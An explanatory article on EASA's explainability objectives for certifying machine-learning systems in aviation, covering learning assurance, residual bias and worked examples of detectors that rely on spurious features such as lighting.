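# Explainability requirements in the safety certification of machine learning

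## How safety certification works and what machine learning changes

In safety certification, a public authority decides whether a product whose failure could kill people may enter service. In civil aviation, the authorities include the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The applicant is the organisation that asks for approval, such as an aircraft manufacturer or the supplier of a landing system. The certifier is the authority, or an assessor acting for it, that judges the applicant's evidence. Explainability requirements are a recent addition to certification for products that contain a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from example data. They require the applicant to explain how the model reaches its outputs, as well as show that the outputs are usually right.

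*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) condenses the European rules for onboard systems into one requirement: a system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The certification authority does not prescribe how to meet it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that professional bodies such as SAE International, RTCA and EUROCAE write technical standards, the authority recognises some of them as acceptable, and the applicant agrees with the authority on which to use.

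### From requirement to code and back

An applicant first works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. Durand and colleagues, two of whom are engineers at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, give an illustrative analysis. A wrong reading of the pitch angle (how far the nose points up or down) could be catastrophic, so the applicant must show that it happens on no more than one approach in a billion. A wrong latitude is hazardous, one rank lower, and the limit is one in ten million. Failing to detect the runway is major, with a limit of one in ten thousand. This limit is looser because, in their design, the detector does not operate the controls, and conventional systems bound and monitor its output. The severity of a failure also determines the development assurance level, from D for minor to A for catastrophic, and higher levels require more checking and documentation.

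Flight tests cannot establish whether software fails once in a billion approaches, because nobody can fly that many. Most of the evidence about software therefore concerns how people built it, and traceability connects that evidence. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the applicant links every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, to the test cases that check those lines, and to the test results.

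For example, an aircraft may be required to sound a warning when it sinks below 500 feet with its wheels up. A certifier can trace this requirement to the few lines of code that compare the height with 500 and read the wheel sensor, and then to the test at 499 feet. The certifier can also start from any line of code and check which requirement it serves. A line that serves none should not be there. This second check can find behaviour that nobody thought to require, which tests written from the requirements are not designed to exercise.

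Engineers draw the sequence as a V. The left arm shows the requirements from top to bottom, first for the aircraft, then for its systems, then for individual items of software. The right arm shows the tests from bottom to top, each of which checks the requirements at the same level on the left.

### What training does to the chain

A neural network, the kind of model that usually handles camera images, is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs come close to the labels. The software that evaluates the formula is ordinary code and can be traced like any other. But the same code could run a runway detector or a cat detector, and only the weights would differ. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues,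 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, rail and car companies, draws a similar distinction between conventional programs, whose behaviour is essentially determined by instructions, and learned ones, whose behaviour is essentially determined by data.

So the applicant would have to trace the weights to requirements, and Durand and colleagues give several reasons why this fails. A model often has millions of weights, and different inputs activate different subsets, so it is impossible to follow the effect of a single weight on the output. Engineers do not derive the weights from physics or from a requirement, as they would when designing a yaw controller. The network's intermediate values often do not correspond to anything a person could name. To connect a weight to a requirement, the applicant would first have to connect the training data to that requirement.

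Writing more detailed requirements would help the applicant little, as Vidot and colleagues show with the runway example. No text or engineering model can describe every way a runway may look, given all the weather, light and sensor defects an aircraft might meet. Developers therefore collect millions of images in the hope that these will complete the specification. If somebody could write the full specification, there would be much less need for the network. Anything else the images have in common also becomes part of the specification, without anyone having reviewed it. Vidot and colleagues warn that training can introduce behaviour that the usual activities neither measure nor prevent, for example because of mislabelled data or a poorly run learning process.

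These researchers diagnose the problem in much the same way but draw opposite conclusions about explanation. Vidot and colleagues expect that explanations could restore some of the lost confidence where the safety level calls for it. Durand and colleagues would treat the model as a black box and judge it by its measured performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. They grant that examining the model's internals helps with debugging, but hold that certification can do without it.

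### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute for the part of the old method that no longer works. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the applicant has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise, which means performing acceptably on new data, and be robust, which means it must keep working in adverse conditions such as snow or fog.

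The W-shaped process, drawn as two Vs side by side, comes from a joint study by EASA and the company Daedalean. In the first V, the applicant trains a model and verifies it. In the second, the applicant converts the model into a form that can run on an aircraft and verifies it again.

For a runway detector, the applicant would start by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work, including altitude, time of day, weather, and the blur and brightness of the camera image. The applicant also sets requirements for the data, such as their origin and the accuracy of the labels. The applicant then collects images, labels and cleans them, and divides them into three sets. The training set is used to adjust the weights, the validation set is used to compare candidate versions, and the test set is held back until the end. For safety-related uses,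 the test set may not share any data points with the other two. To check completeness, the applicant can divide the operational design domain into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and count the images in each. If the box for low sun in haze is empty, the applicant would need to fly again to collect more images. EASA concedes that this check is limited for images, because nobody can codify every possible background.

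The applicant then trains the model. It fixes the architecture, the learning algorithm and the acceptable error levels beforehand, and compares trained versions until one reaches the expected performance. For the verification of the learning, the applicant tests that version on the held-out test set and under sensor noise and adverse conditions. If the model falls short, the developers go back to the data or the training settings. The test set may then no longer be independent, because the developers' choices now depend on it, so they may need to build a new one.

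In the implementation stage, engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts used only for training, and convert the model to a format that the onboard computer can run. To fit the model on a small computer, they often delete some weights or store them with fewer digits. If such a change alters the model's behaviour, EASA has the applicant return to the learning stage to verify it. The applicant then verifies the converted model by running the test set again and checking that its outputs match the original model's within agreed tolerances. Ordinary integration testing follows.

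Generalisation is the hardest of these things to demonstrate. Let G be the gap between the error rate in operation and the error rate measured during development. EASA wants the applicant to support a statement of the form P(G < ε) > 1 − δ, which means that, with probability above 1 − δ over the training sets that chance could have supplied, the gap stays below ε. The classical result that EASA cites puts the limit at

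G < √[ (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N ]

where N is the number of training examples and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. With d at one million and N at one hundred million images, the limit comes out at about 0.23. A detector that errs on 1% of its training images could then, as far as the mathematics guarantees anything, err on 24% of images in service. EASA acknowledges that for large networks such limits are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. For the time being it points applicants to limits computed from a large test set, which puts a great deal of weight on that set.

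None of this is binding law yet, and until rules are in force, applicants have to work from the concept paper. EASA published a first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to further techniques and to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

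### Explainability

The W-shaped process gives a certifier repeatable evidence about the data, the training and the measured performance. It has no equivalent of the upward check, in which the certifier picks a piece of the finished program and asks what it is for. Explainability is an attempt to recover part of that check.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to provide a person with understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a machine-learning application produces its results, with a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. An explanation is the information itself. Under this definition, both depend on the audience, since an account of the network's internal layers may be what a developer needs but mean nothing to a pilot on final approach.

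Development explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. EASA wants it partly to establish causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs, find where the model stops working, and reveal undesirable bias. Operational explainability serves the person using the system while it runs, who needs to anticipate what it will do and decide how far to trust it.

Explanations also differ in what they cover. An item-level explanation describes the whole trained model, for example that a runway detector relies mainly on the two long edges of the runway and the painted threshold markings. An output-level explanation covers one output, for example that the detector reported a runway in a particular frame because of a straight canal in the lower left corner. Researchers usually call these global and local explanations. Different audiences can want the same level of explanation.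 An accident investigator and a pilot both want an output-level explanation, the investigator for the moment when things went wrong, but the pilot needs a simpler one much faster.

### Three meanings of bias

EASA lists undesirable bias, in both datasets and models, among the things explanations should reveal. Bias has a third meaning in discussions of fairness, and the three are easy to confuse.

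A dataset is biased when it misrepresents the conditions in which the model will operate. EASA's examples are data that all came from one source, a development camera that differed from the one in service, and genuine readings that someone deleted as outliers.

A model is biased when it errs systematically, in the same direction or in the same circumstances. Some bias is unavoidable because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, every choice in machine learning, from the data protocol to the measure of error, introduces its own. They divide the resulting error into three parts. The first arises because the family of models may contain nothing close to the true relationship, the second because the data sample is finite, and the third because the optimiser stops short of the best available solution. EASA also uses "bias" in a narrower statistical sense, to mean the average of a model's error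 on the data used in development. This average can be small even when the error is large in one part of the operational design domain, so a low value does not rule out bias in the broader sense.

In ordinary speech, bias mostly means unfair treatment of people. EASA deals with that in a separate ethics assessment, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "unfair bias avoidance" there beside matters such as data privacy and the loss of human skills. Unfair bias can also be a safety problem. The AI Act provision that Waller quotes covers both biases likely to affect health and safety and those that lead to discrimination, and a speech recogniser that fails on some controllers' accents would be both unfair and dangerous. A runway detector cannot treat people unfairly, so for equipment of that kind the concern is datasets and systematic model error, especially residual bias.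 Residual bias is a systematic error or unwanted dependence that remains in the trained model after the data checks and performance tests.

A common source of residual bias is a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the data but not reliably in the world. Suppose a company trains a model to find cracks in aircraft parts using photographs from its repair archive, where inspectors circled each crack in chalk before taking the picture. The model can score very well by detecting the chalk, but it may then miss cracks in parts newly removed from an aircraft, which nobody has found and circled yet.

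## What the rules ask developers to explain, and to whom

In its guidance, EASA asks developers to search a model for a dependence like the one on chalk, but European aviation law does not yet require this. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper has a section on development explainability with nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09. EXP-01 to EXP-03 cover explanation in the ordinary sense: who needs it, for what purpose, and by which methods the applicant will supply it. EXP-04 to EXP-09 cover functions that run while the system is in service, such as confidence scores, monitors and data recording.

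An objective is something the applicant should achieve. For many objectives, EASA also gives an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that it expects to accept. Residual bias appears in one of these means of compliance but not in the objective itself, so an applicant could in principle propose another way to comply.

### Stakeholders, needs and methods

In EXP-01, EASA asks the applicant to list everyone other than the end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, along with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including what the applicant assumes about their training. EASA expects the list to include at least engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Pilots and air traffic controllers belong on a separate list of end users. The assumptions about training matter because an assessor who has spent a career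 on conventional software may take a heat map over a runway image as proof that the detector found the runway for good reasons, whereas a machine-learning engineer knows that the map can look right by accident.

Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each of these people or groups needs explained. EASA limits this to needs that support development and learning assurance, so a need for general reassurance would not qualify.

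Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents the methods that meet those needs, at item level, output level or both. For examples, EASA refers to *CoDANN II*, a study of neural networks in aviation by Daedalean and EASA. Its item-level methods include displaying the small visual patterns that a network's filters respond to, generating artificial images that activate one part of the network, and collecting the real images that activate it most. Its output-level methods include fitting a simpler model that imitates the network near one input, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced one output. EASA calls these examples illustrative because they particularly suit image networks, and it sets no minimum standard for a method. It describes explainability as a key area of research and expects to add objectives as best practices emerge.

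How much explanation an applicant must provide depends mainly on how dangerous a failure would be. EASA sorts systems by how much they take over from people: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation. It expects development explainability to be necessary at all three levels, but the need for operational explainability varies much more with the level. A display that only improves a pilot's view of nearby traffic needs no special explanations for the pilot, because existing rules on cockpit design cover it. The applicant would still have to explain the model behind it to the certifier.

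### The three goals of EXP-02

In the means of compliance for EXP-02, EASA writes that explainability should support at least three goals: "strengthening the input-output link", detection of residual bias, and absence of unintended behaviours. EASA gives each goal only one line, so readers have to work out much of the meaning from the rest of the concept paper.

Of the three, the link between input and output is closest to the traceability of conventional software. Test results establish this link only statistically for a network, for example by showing that a detector was right on 9,950 of 10,000 images. A stronger link would connect the output to particular properties of the image. The applicant might show that the reported position of the runway follows its two long edges and hardly changes with the colour of the surrounding fields. EASA would like the relationships to be causal, which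 is hard to show because edges and correct outputs could occur together in every test image even if the model didn't use the edges.

EASA asks developers to detect residual bias in the "trained and/or inference model". The inference model is the converted version that runs on the aircraft, and conversion could introduce a bias that the original did not have. Suppose storing the weights with fewer digits makes the detector less sensitive to worn paint on the runway threshold, so that it relies more on the approach lights. If nearly every test image shows both paint and lights, accuracy on the test set may stay within the agreed tolerance. EASA does not specify how small a dependence the detection method must be able to find, or how much bias may remain in an approved product.

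Unintended behaviour includes more than bias. Airports mark closed runways with large crosses, and a detector might locate closed runways as readily as open ones. If the people labelling the images marked both as "runway", detecting a closed runway is correct according to the data, but it is still unintended because nobody meant the system to guide an aircraft towards one.

Showing that a system has no unintended behaviour is much harder than showing that it has some. An explanation can reveal one unintended behaviour, but no collection of examples can show that none is left. Mathematical proof does not establish this either. In its 2023 draft of Issue 02, EASA judged that formal methods, which prove properties of software, appeared limited to local evaluations, meaning small regions around particular inputs. Read literally, the word "support" makes explanation one part of the case for absence,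 alongside robustness tests and monitoring. EASA concedes in Issue 02 that current technology may fall short of what some of its objectives envisage, and that seems likely to be true of this goal.

### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition because it provides confidence in the model, and "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical".

An applicant cannot use explanations to make up for thin data or a failed test. The concept paper does not argue this at length, but a badly trained model shows why. Suppose a company trains a runway detector on 500 images from one airport. For an image the detector handles correctly, a saliency map may highlight the runway's edges. On the next image, from a different airport, the same network may respond to a road. Even if the first map accurately explains the first output, it gives the certifier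 no evidence of how the network will behave on other approaches.

Learning assurance also depends on explanation. EASA expects explanation methods to support the objectives of learning assurance, and it acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough. If an explanation reveals that the detector relies on approach lights, the developers may have to collect images with the lights off, retrain the model and repeat the tests. They would then have to explain the new version too, because the earlier explanation describes the old model.

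EASA also covers the reuse of an approved model. For a new application, all nine objectives apply again. For a new installation or a changed development environment, EASA expects the stakeholders and their needs to stay the same, but the applicant revisits the methods. If only the onboard computer changes, the applicant can rely on the earlier work for EXP-01 to EXP-03. This is hard to reconcile with the goal of finding residual bias in the converted model, unless the applicant runs the documented methods again on the new computer.

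### Confidence, monitoring and recording

EXP-04 to EXP-08 add checks on the system in operation. EASA wants the system to give a confidence level for each output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty (EXP-04). The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (EXP-05), its outputs stay within the specified performance limits (EXP-06), and its confidence stays at the specified level (EXP-07). The applicant should include the monitoring results in the recorded data (EXP-08).

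Input monitoring covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. The distribution can shift even when every input stays within range. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 0.1% of clear frames and 2% of drizzle frames, and that drizzle made up a tenth of the development data. The expected miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. If an airline's flights produce nine-tenths drizzle frames, the rate rises about sixfold, to 1.81%, even though every frame is within the permitted range.

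EASA lists these objectives under explainability, but the monitoring functions mostly show when the system is near or beyond its limits, not why the model produced an output. For example, a detector may mistake a straight canal for a runway with high confidence, on an image inside the operational design domain, and give an output of a plausible shape. None of the monitors would then raise an alert.

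EXP-09, on recording, comes closer to explanation, because nobody can explain an output after an accident without knowing the input. EASA distinguishes three uses of the recorded data: the operator monitors the safety of its flights, the applicant checks whether the system still behaves as expected, and the official investigator reconstructs an accident or serious incident. For an airborne system, the investigator's data must be stored in crashworthy memory on the aircraft. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and capture enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs.

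For a camera system this is a lot of data. A monochrome camera that produces two million one-byte pixels per frame, at ten frames a second, generates 3.6 gigabytes in a three-minute approach. Engineers would want to compress the images, but if compression removes fine detail, an investigator who runs the same model on a stored frame may get a different output from the one in the accident.

### A worked example: locating a runway

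Suppose an applicant wants approval for a camera system that helps pilots on approach. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and displays it. The table applies EXP-01 and EXP-02 to this system. The answers and figures are invented, and EASA has not endorsed them.

| Stakeholder and assumed expertise | Question | Level | Acceptable answer | Inadequate answer |
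|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, expert in neural networks | Which parts of the image determine the corner positions? | Item | Across 6,000 test images, the corners follow the long edges and threshold markings. At dusk they also follow the approach lights, which the team has logged as a defect. | Ten images in which the heat map covers the runway |
| Safety engineer, expert in failure analysis but not in machine learning | When can the position be wrong while confidence is high? | Item | On wet runways in low sun, in about 1 frame in 400, because reflections resemble painted edges. A comparison with satellite positioning catches these errors. | The average error over the whole test set |
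| Certifier, expert in airborne software, with basic training in machine learning | Does the model depend on anything it should not, and did conversion change this? | Item | A list of the features examined, the method used for each, the smallest effect it could detect, and the results for both versions of the model. The list also names relevant features that the applicant did not examine. | A statement that the applicant found no bias |
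| Maintenance engineer, expert in onboard equipment | Why did one aircraft's system miss the runway several times this week? | Output | On each of these approaches, the input monitor recorded more blur than the limit allows, which points to the camera. | A list of low confidence scores |
| Accident investigator, expert in flight data, with access to a specialist | Why did the system place the runway 40 metres too far left just before the accident? | Output | The recorded frames and outputs in order, with an analysis showing that the model took the edge of a parallel taxiway for the runway's left edge. | A description of what the model usually relies on |

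The certifier's row is the most demanding, because "no bias found" means little unless the certifier knows which biases the search could have detected. Suppose the camera covers 40 degrees with 2,000 pixels across, so that each pixel spans 0.02 degrees, or about one metre at a distance of three kilometres. If the applicant's method detects only features that move a corner by 20 pixels or more, it would miss a dependence that shifts the runway's estimated position by 15 metres. Many large runways are 45 metres wide, so this error would be a third of the width.

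The table omits the pilot because EXP-01 excludes end users. A pilot on approach might need only a brief message that glare is preventing the system from confirming the runway. EASA proposes to assess such explanations by their understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

### How the wording and its legal status have changed

The first version of objective EXP-02, in EASA's Issue 01 of December 2021, did not include the three goals. It asked applicants to "specify the set of explanations to be provided" for each stakeholder, so an applicant could have complied by listing some heat maps. EASA (2023) added the goals in the draft of Issue 02, published on 24 February 2023. Under the final wording, an applicant has to begin with what the explanations are for.

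That draft referred to "residual biases" and the absence of "unintended functions". The final Issue 02 replaced "unintended functions" with "unintended behaviours", which widens the goal. A network is unlikely to acquire a complete extra function, but it can easily react to something that nobody intended it to use.

Certifiers also became more prominent in Issue 02. Issue 01 said they need explanations, but its list of roles that drive the need for explainability covered only developers, users and people who analyse the system after operation. Issue 02 added a group for approval and certification, and listed support for certification and oversight among the purposes of explanation. EASA also moved development explainability out of a general chapter on explainability and placed it beside learning assurance. It removed the minimum retention periods of 30 days for monitoring data and 60 days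 for investigation data from the recording objective, which was EXP-04 in Issue 01.

| Document | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 01 | December 2021 | Non-binding guidance, since replaced |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Non-binding guidance, which EASA can bring into individual projects |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules; consultation closed in March 2026 |
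| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance; consultation closed in August 2026 |

Issue 02 is non-binding in that no law imposes its objectives on everyone, but they could still govern an individual applicant's approval. EASA can refer to the guidance in a certification review item, a document in which the authority and an applicant settle a particular question for one project. Complying with the guidance does not guarantee approval, since EASA states that the guidance gives no warranty of fitness for final approval.

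The wording of Issue 02 may also carry over into later rules. EASA names Issue 02 as the basis for its rulemaking in the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The agency plans a general framework first, then generic means of compliance and guidance, and then changes to the rules for individual areas such as airworthiness, air operations and air traffic management.

NPA 2025-07 is the first product of that work. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2). EASA's summary does not mention residual bias. According to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade magazine article on the proposal, EASA lists explainability among the framework's elements but emphasises operational explainability, which should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene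 safely. The article also says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning in service. This ban makes development explainability more useful, because an explanation of a frozen model remains valid until the next controlled update.

The same article reports a stricter position from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks. EASA speaks only of opening the black box "as much as practicable". If an applicant has done what is practicable and the model is still opaque, the pilots' position implies refusal, while EASA's leaves room for approval with limits on the system's use.

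Proposed Issue 03 appeared on 3 June 2026. EASA's announcement does not mention explainability. A blog post on the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA keeps the division between development and operational explainability, but does not mention the three goals of EXP-02.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors in September, EASA (2026) suggested questions that an authority could ask applicants. The questions on assurance cover how the applicant selected and labelled the data and how it verified performance, generalisation and robustness. Explanations come up only in the questions on the human role, together with alerts, override and training, and no question covers what the model relies on.

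### Explaining a model and disclosing its limits

In that paper, EASA treats transparency and explainability as one theme, which covers the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This combines two requirements. The applicant must explain how the model reaches its outputs, and must also be transparent about its limits by stating where it works, how well, and where nobody should use it. The manual for a runway detector might state that it finds 99.7% of runways in clear daylight and that crews must not use it over snow. Both statements could be true of a detector that relies on the approach lights, but they would give a reader no reason to suspect that it does.

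Medical regulators distinguish transparency from explainability fairly explicitly. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with its Canadian and British counterparts, published non-binding guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. A manufacturer can therefore be transparent about a device even if nobody can explain its logic.

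The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in 2024. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It calls for an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI elements are safe enough, and an explanation of the model can form part of the evidence. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York for machine learning in autonomous systems of any kind, takes a similar approach, with an argument for each stage from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. The only model requirements it always expects concern performance and robustness, so an AMLAS argument could be complete without explaining how the model reaches its outputs, unless the safety analysis of the particular system called for an explanation.

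The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for the agency's own work. It separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, but it has no numbered objectives comparable to Europe's EXP-01 to EXP-09. Developers therefore face more specific requests for explanation in Europe than in the US.

ISO/IEC (2025), a standard that applies across industries, is the closest match to EASA's sequence of stakeholder, need and method. It describes approaches for meeting the explainability objectives of different stakeholders, including industry, policymakers and end users. As a technical specification, it too is voluntary.

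Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations. The duty to explain is weaker, because the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its outputs only "where applicable".

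These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends EASA's founding regulation so that future aviation rules take them into account. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original timetable applied most high-risk requirements from August 2026, and those for AI in products already subject to safety law from August 2027. Applicants can no longer plan by those dates. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and EASA's founding regulation to simplify how the rules take effect. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), from the European research project on trustworthy AI THEMIS 5.0, reports that new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026.

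The Act and EASA's guidance also direct developers to look for bias in different places. The provision Waller quotes on biases affecting health and safety is in Article 10, which covers data and data governance, so a provider examines the datasets. In EXP-02, EASA assumes that the applicant has already examined the datasets and that the trained model may still contain bias.

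## Why data checks and performance tests leave some biases hidden

A model with a residual bias can pass the performance tests because the test data contain the same bias. An applicant usually collects one dataset and divides it at random into training, validation and test sets. If a spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the full dataset, it does so in all three sets. The optimiser lowers the training error by making the output depend on the feature, and the model then scores well on the test set because the feature also predicts the right answer there.

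This is different from overfitting, in which a model memorises details of individual training examples. A test set contains new examples from the same source as the training data. The memorised details don't recur in those examples, so an overfitted model does badly on them. A spurious feature does recur, so the test set can't expose the model's reliance on it.

### An obstacle detector that relies on lighting

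Suppose a company trains a camera system to detect obstacles on taxiways. Real obstacles are rare, so staff place objects on a closed taxiway in the evening and photograph them under work lights. The images without obstacles come from ordinary taxiing. Half of the images show an obstacle. Glow from a work light appears on the pavement in 96% of the images with obstacles. It also appears in 4% of the images without them, because some aircraft passed a lit building site.

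A model could report an obstacle whenever it detects the glow, regardless of the objects in the image. The table compares such a model, on 10,000 test images, with one that bases its reports on the objects and is right 96% of the time under any lighting.

| Test images | Number | Correct, glow only | Correct, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, glow | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,608 |
| Obstacle, no glow | 200 | 0 | 192 |
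| Clear, glow | 200 | 0 | 192 |
| Clear, no glow | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,608 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,600 | 9,600 |

Both models score 96% on 10,000 test images. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 points either side. This interval accounts only for chance in which images were included in the test set. Testing on a million images from the same sessions would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred around the same misleading figure.

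If the glow appears in a share *a* of obstacle images and a share *b* of clear ones, the accuracy of the glow-only model is ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*). At an airport where work lights are unrelated to obstacles, *a* equals *b* and the accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The safety risk can be greater than that figure suggests. If only 5% of scenes are lit, the model misses 95% of the obstacles. If obstacles appear in one image in a thousand, its overall accuracy would still be about 95%, because it correctly classifies most images of empty pavement.

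The test set contains evidence of the bias, because the glow and the right answer conflict in 400 images and the glow-only model gets them all wrong. But an engineer has to sort the results by glow to see this. Sorting by an unrelated property, such as the direction of the taxiway, would show about 96% accuracy in every group. If the company recorded thirty properties of each image, it could sort by each of them in an afternoon. But it probably did not record whether a work light was on, because nobody thought it mattered.

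An engineer might also find the pattern by looking through the errors, since every missed obstacle is unlit and every false alarm is lit. EASA asks applicants to look for systematic errors that the model makes on the training data. This can work if the feature is visible and the dependence is strong, but most trained models would probably combine several features, which makes the pattern harder to spot.

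Suppose the scene is easy to read in 80% of images, whatever the lighting, and a model is always right about those. If it guesses on the rest, it scores 90%. If it uses the glow for the rest, it scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.96, or 99.2%. A developer comparing the two versions on the validation set will choose the second. That version makes only 80 errors on the test set, all in images that are hard to read, so an engineer could easily attribute them to that difficulty. At the new airport both versions are right 90% of the time, so the chosen version's error rate rises from 0.8% to 10%.

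### What the earlier checks catch and assume

Data checks come first in learning assurance. EASA expects the applicant to show that the data are complete and that they are representative, meaning they follow the right distribution. For simple properties such as altitude or brightness, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution. For images, EASA suggests methods that reduce each image to a few numbers, or a separate program that estimates whether a dataset comes from the intended distribution. It acknowledges that reliable information about the real distribution is hard to get, and that assessing completeness mostly takes extensive expert work and judgement.

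Data checks catch missing conditions, such as a dataset with no night images. They can catch a spurious feature only if they include that feature and compare it with the label. The taxiway data would pass a check on lighting alone, because 5,000 test images have the glow and 5,000 don't. The problem appears only when someone counts lit and unlit images separately for obstacles and clear pavement.

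EASA bans data points shared between the test set and the other sets, which prevents a model from scoring well on images it has already seen. But different images in the training and test sets can still be lit by the same work light. EASA also suggests a similarity analysis between training and test data, which could even count in the applicant's favour here, since the two sets are alike in their lighting as in everything else.

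Sometimes a data check is enough. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that many early models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were trained on a collection in which the patients without COVID-19 were children aged one to five. The patients with COVID-19 were not children, so a model could separate the groups by chest size. Tabulating age against diagnosis would have revealed the problem. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers removed such known differences by addressing the large age gaps, avoiding low-resolution images taken from PDF files, and cropping the X-rays to the lungs. Their models still used features specific to the source of the data, and the researchers could only hypothesize about what these were, such as the patient's posture or the signature of a particular X-ray machine.

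Test accuracy shows whether a model has overfitted or failed to learn the task. It is good evidence of performance in operation only if features relate to answers in the same way there as in the test set. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers of medical image models often overlook poor generalisation because their test images come from the same population sample as their training images.

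Generalisation bounds rest on the same assumption, stated as a condition of the theorem. For a fixed model and N independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by ε or more to at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). With 10,000 images and ε at 1.36 percentage points, this limit is about 5%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the glow-only detector's error rate lies between about 2.6% and 5.4%, although at the new airport it is 50%. The theorem is still correct, because "true error" means the error on images drawn in the same way as the test set. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that inputs must fit the right distribution as an essential prerequisite for any performance guarantee. EASA also asks the applicant to verify the bounds on the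 test set, but the taxiway detector would pass that check too.

Robustness tests change the inputs. EASA wants the applicant to try sensor noise, bad weather, inputs from outside the intended distribution, and adversarial inputs, which someone has constructed to make the model fail. These tests catch a model that fails under the changes the tester chose, but they expose its reliance on a spurious feature only if one of those changes removes the feature or separates it from the right answer. Fog blurs the outline of a small object more than it hides a broad patch of light, so the glow-only detector might do better in the fog test than one that relies on the object's outline. An adversarial search could find that brightening the pavement triggers a false alarm. This would give the tester a useful lead, but the tester might just add the altered images to the training set without investigating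 further.

EASA also asks whether small changes to the training data or the random starting weights lead to a very different model. A model that relies on a strong spurious feature would easily pass this test, since it would learn the same feature in every training run.

### A true pattern that was dangerous to act on

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. A mid-1990s project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC (area under the curve) is here the probability that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect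 ranking gives 1.

The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

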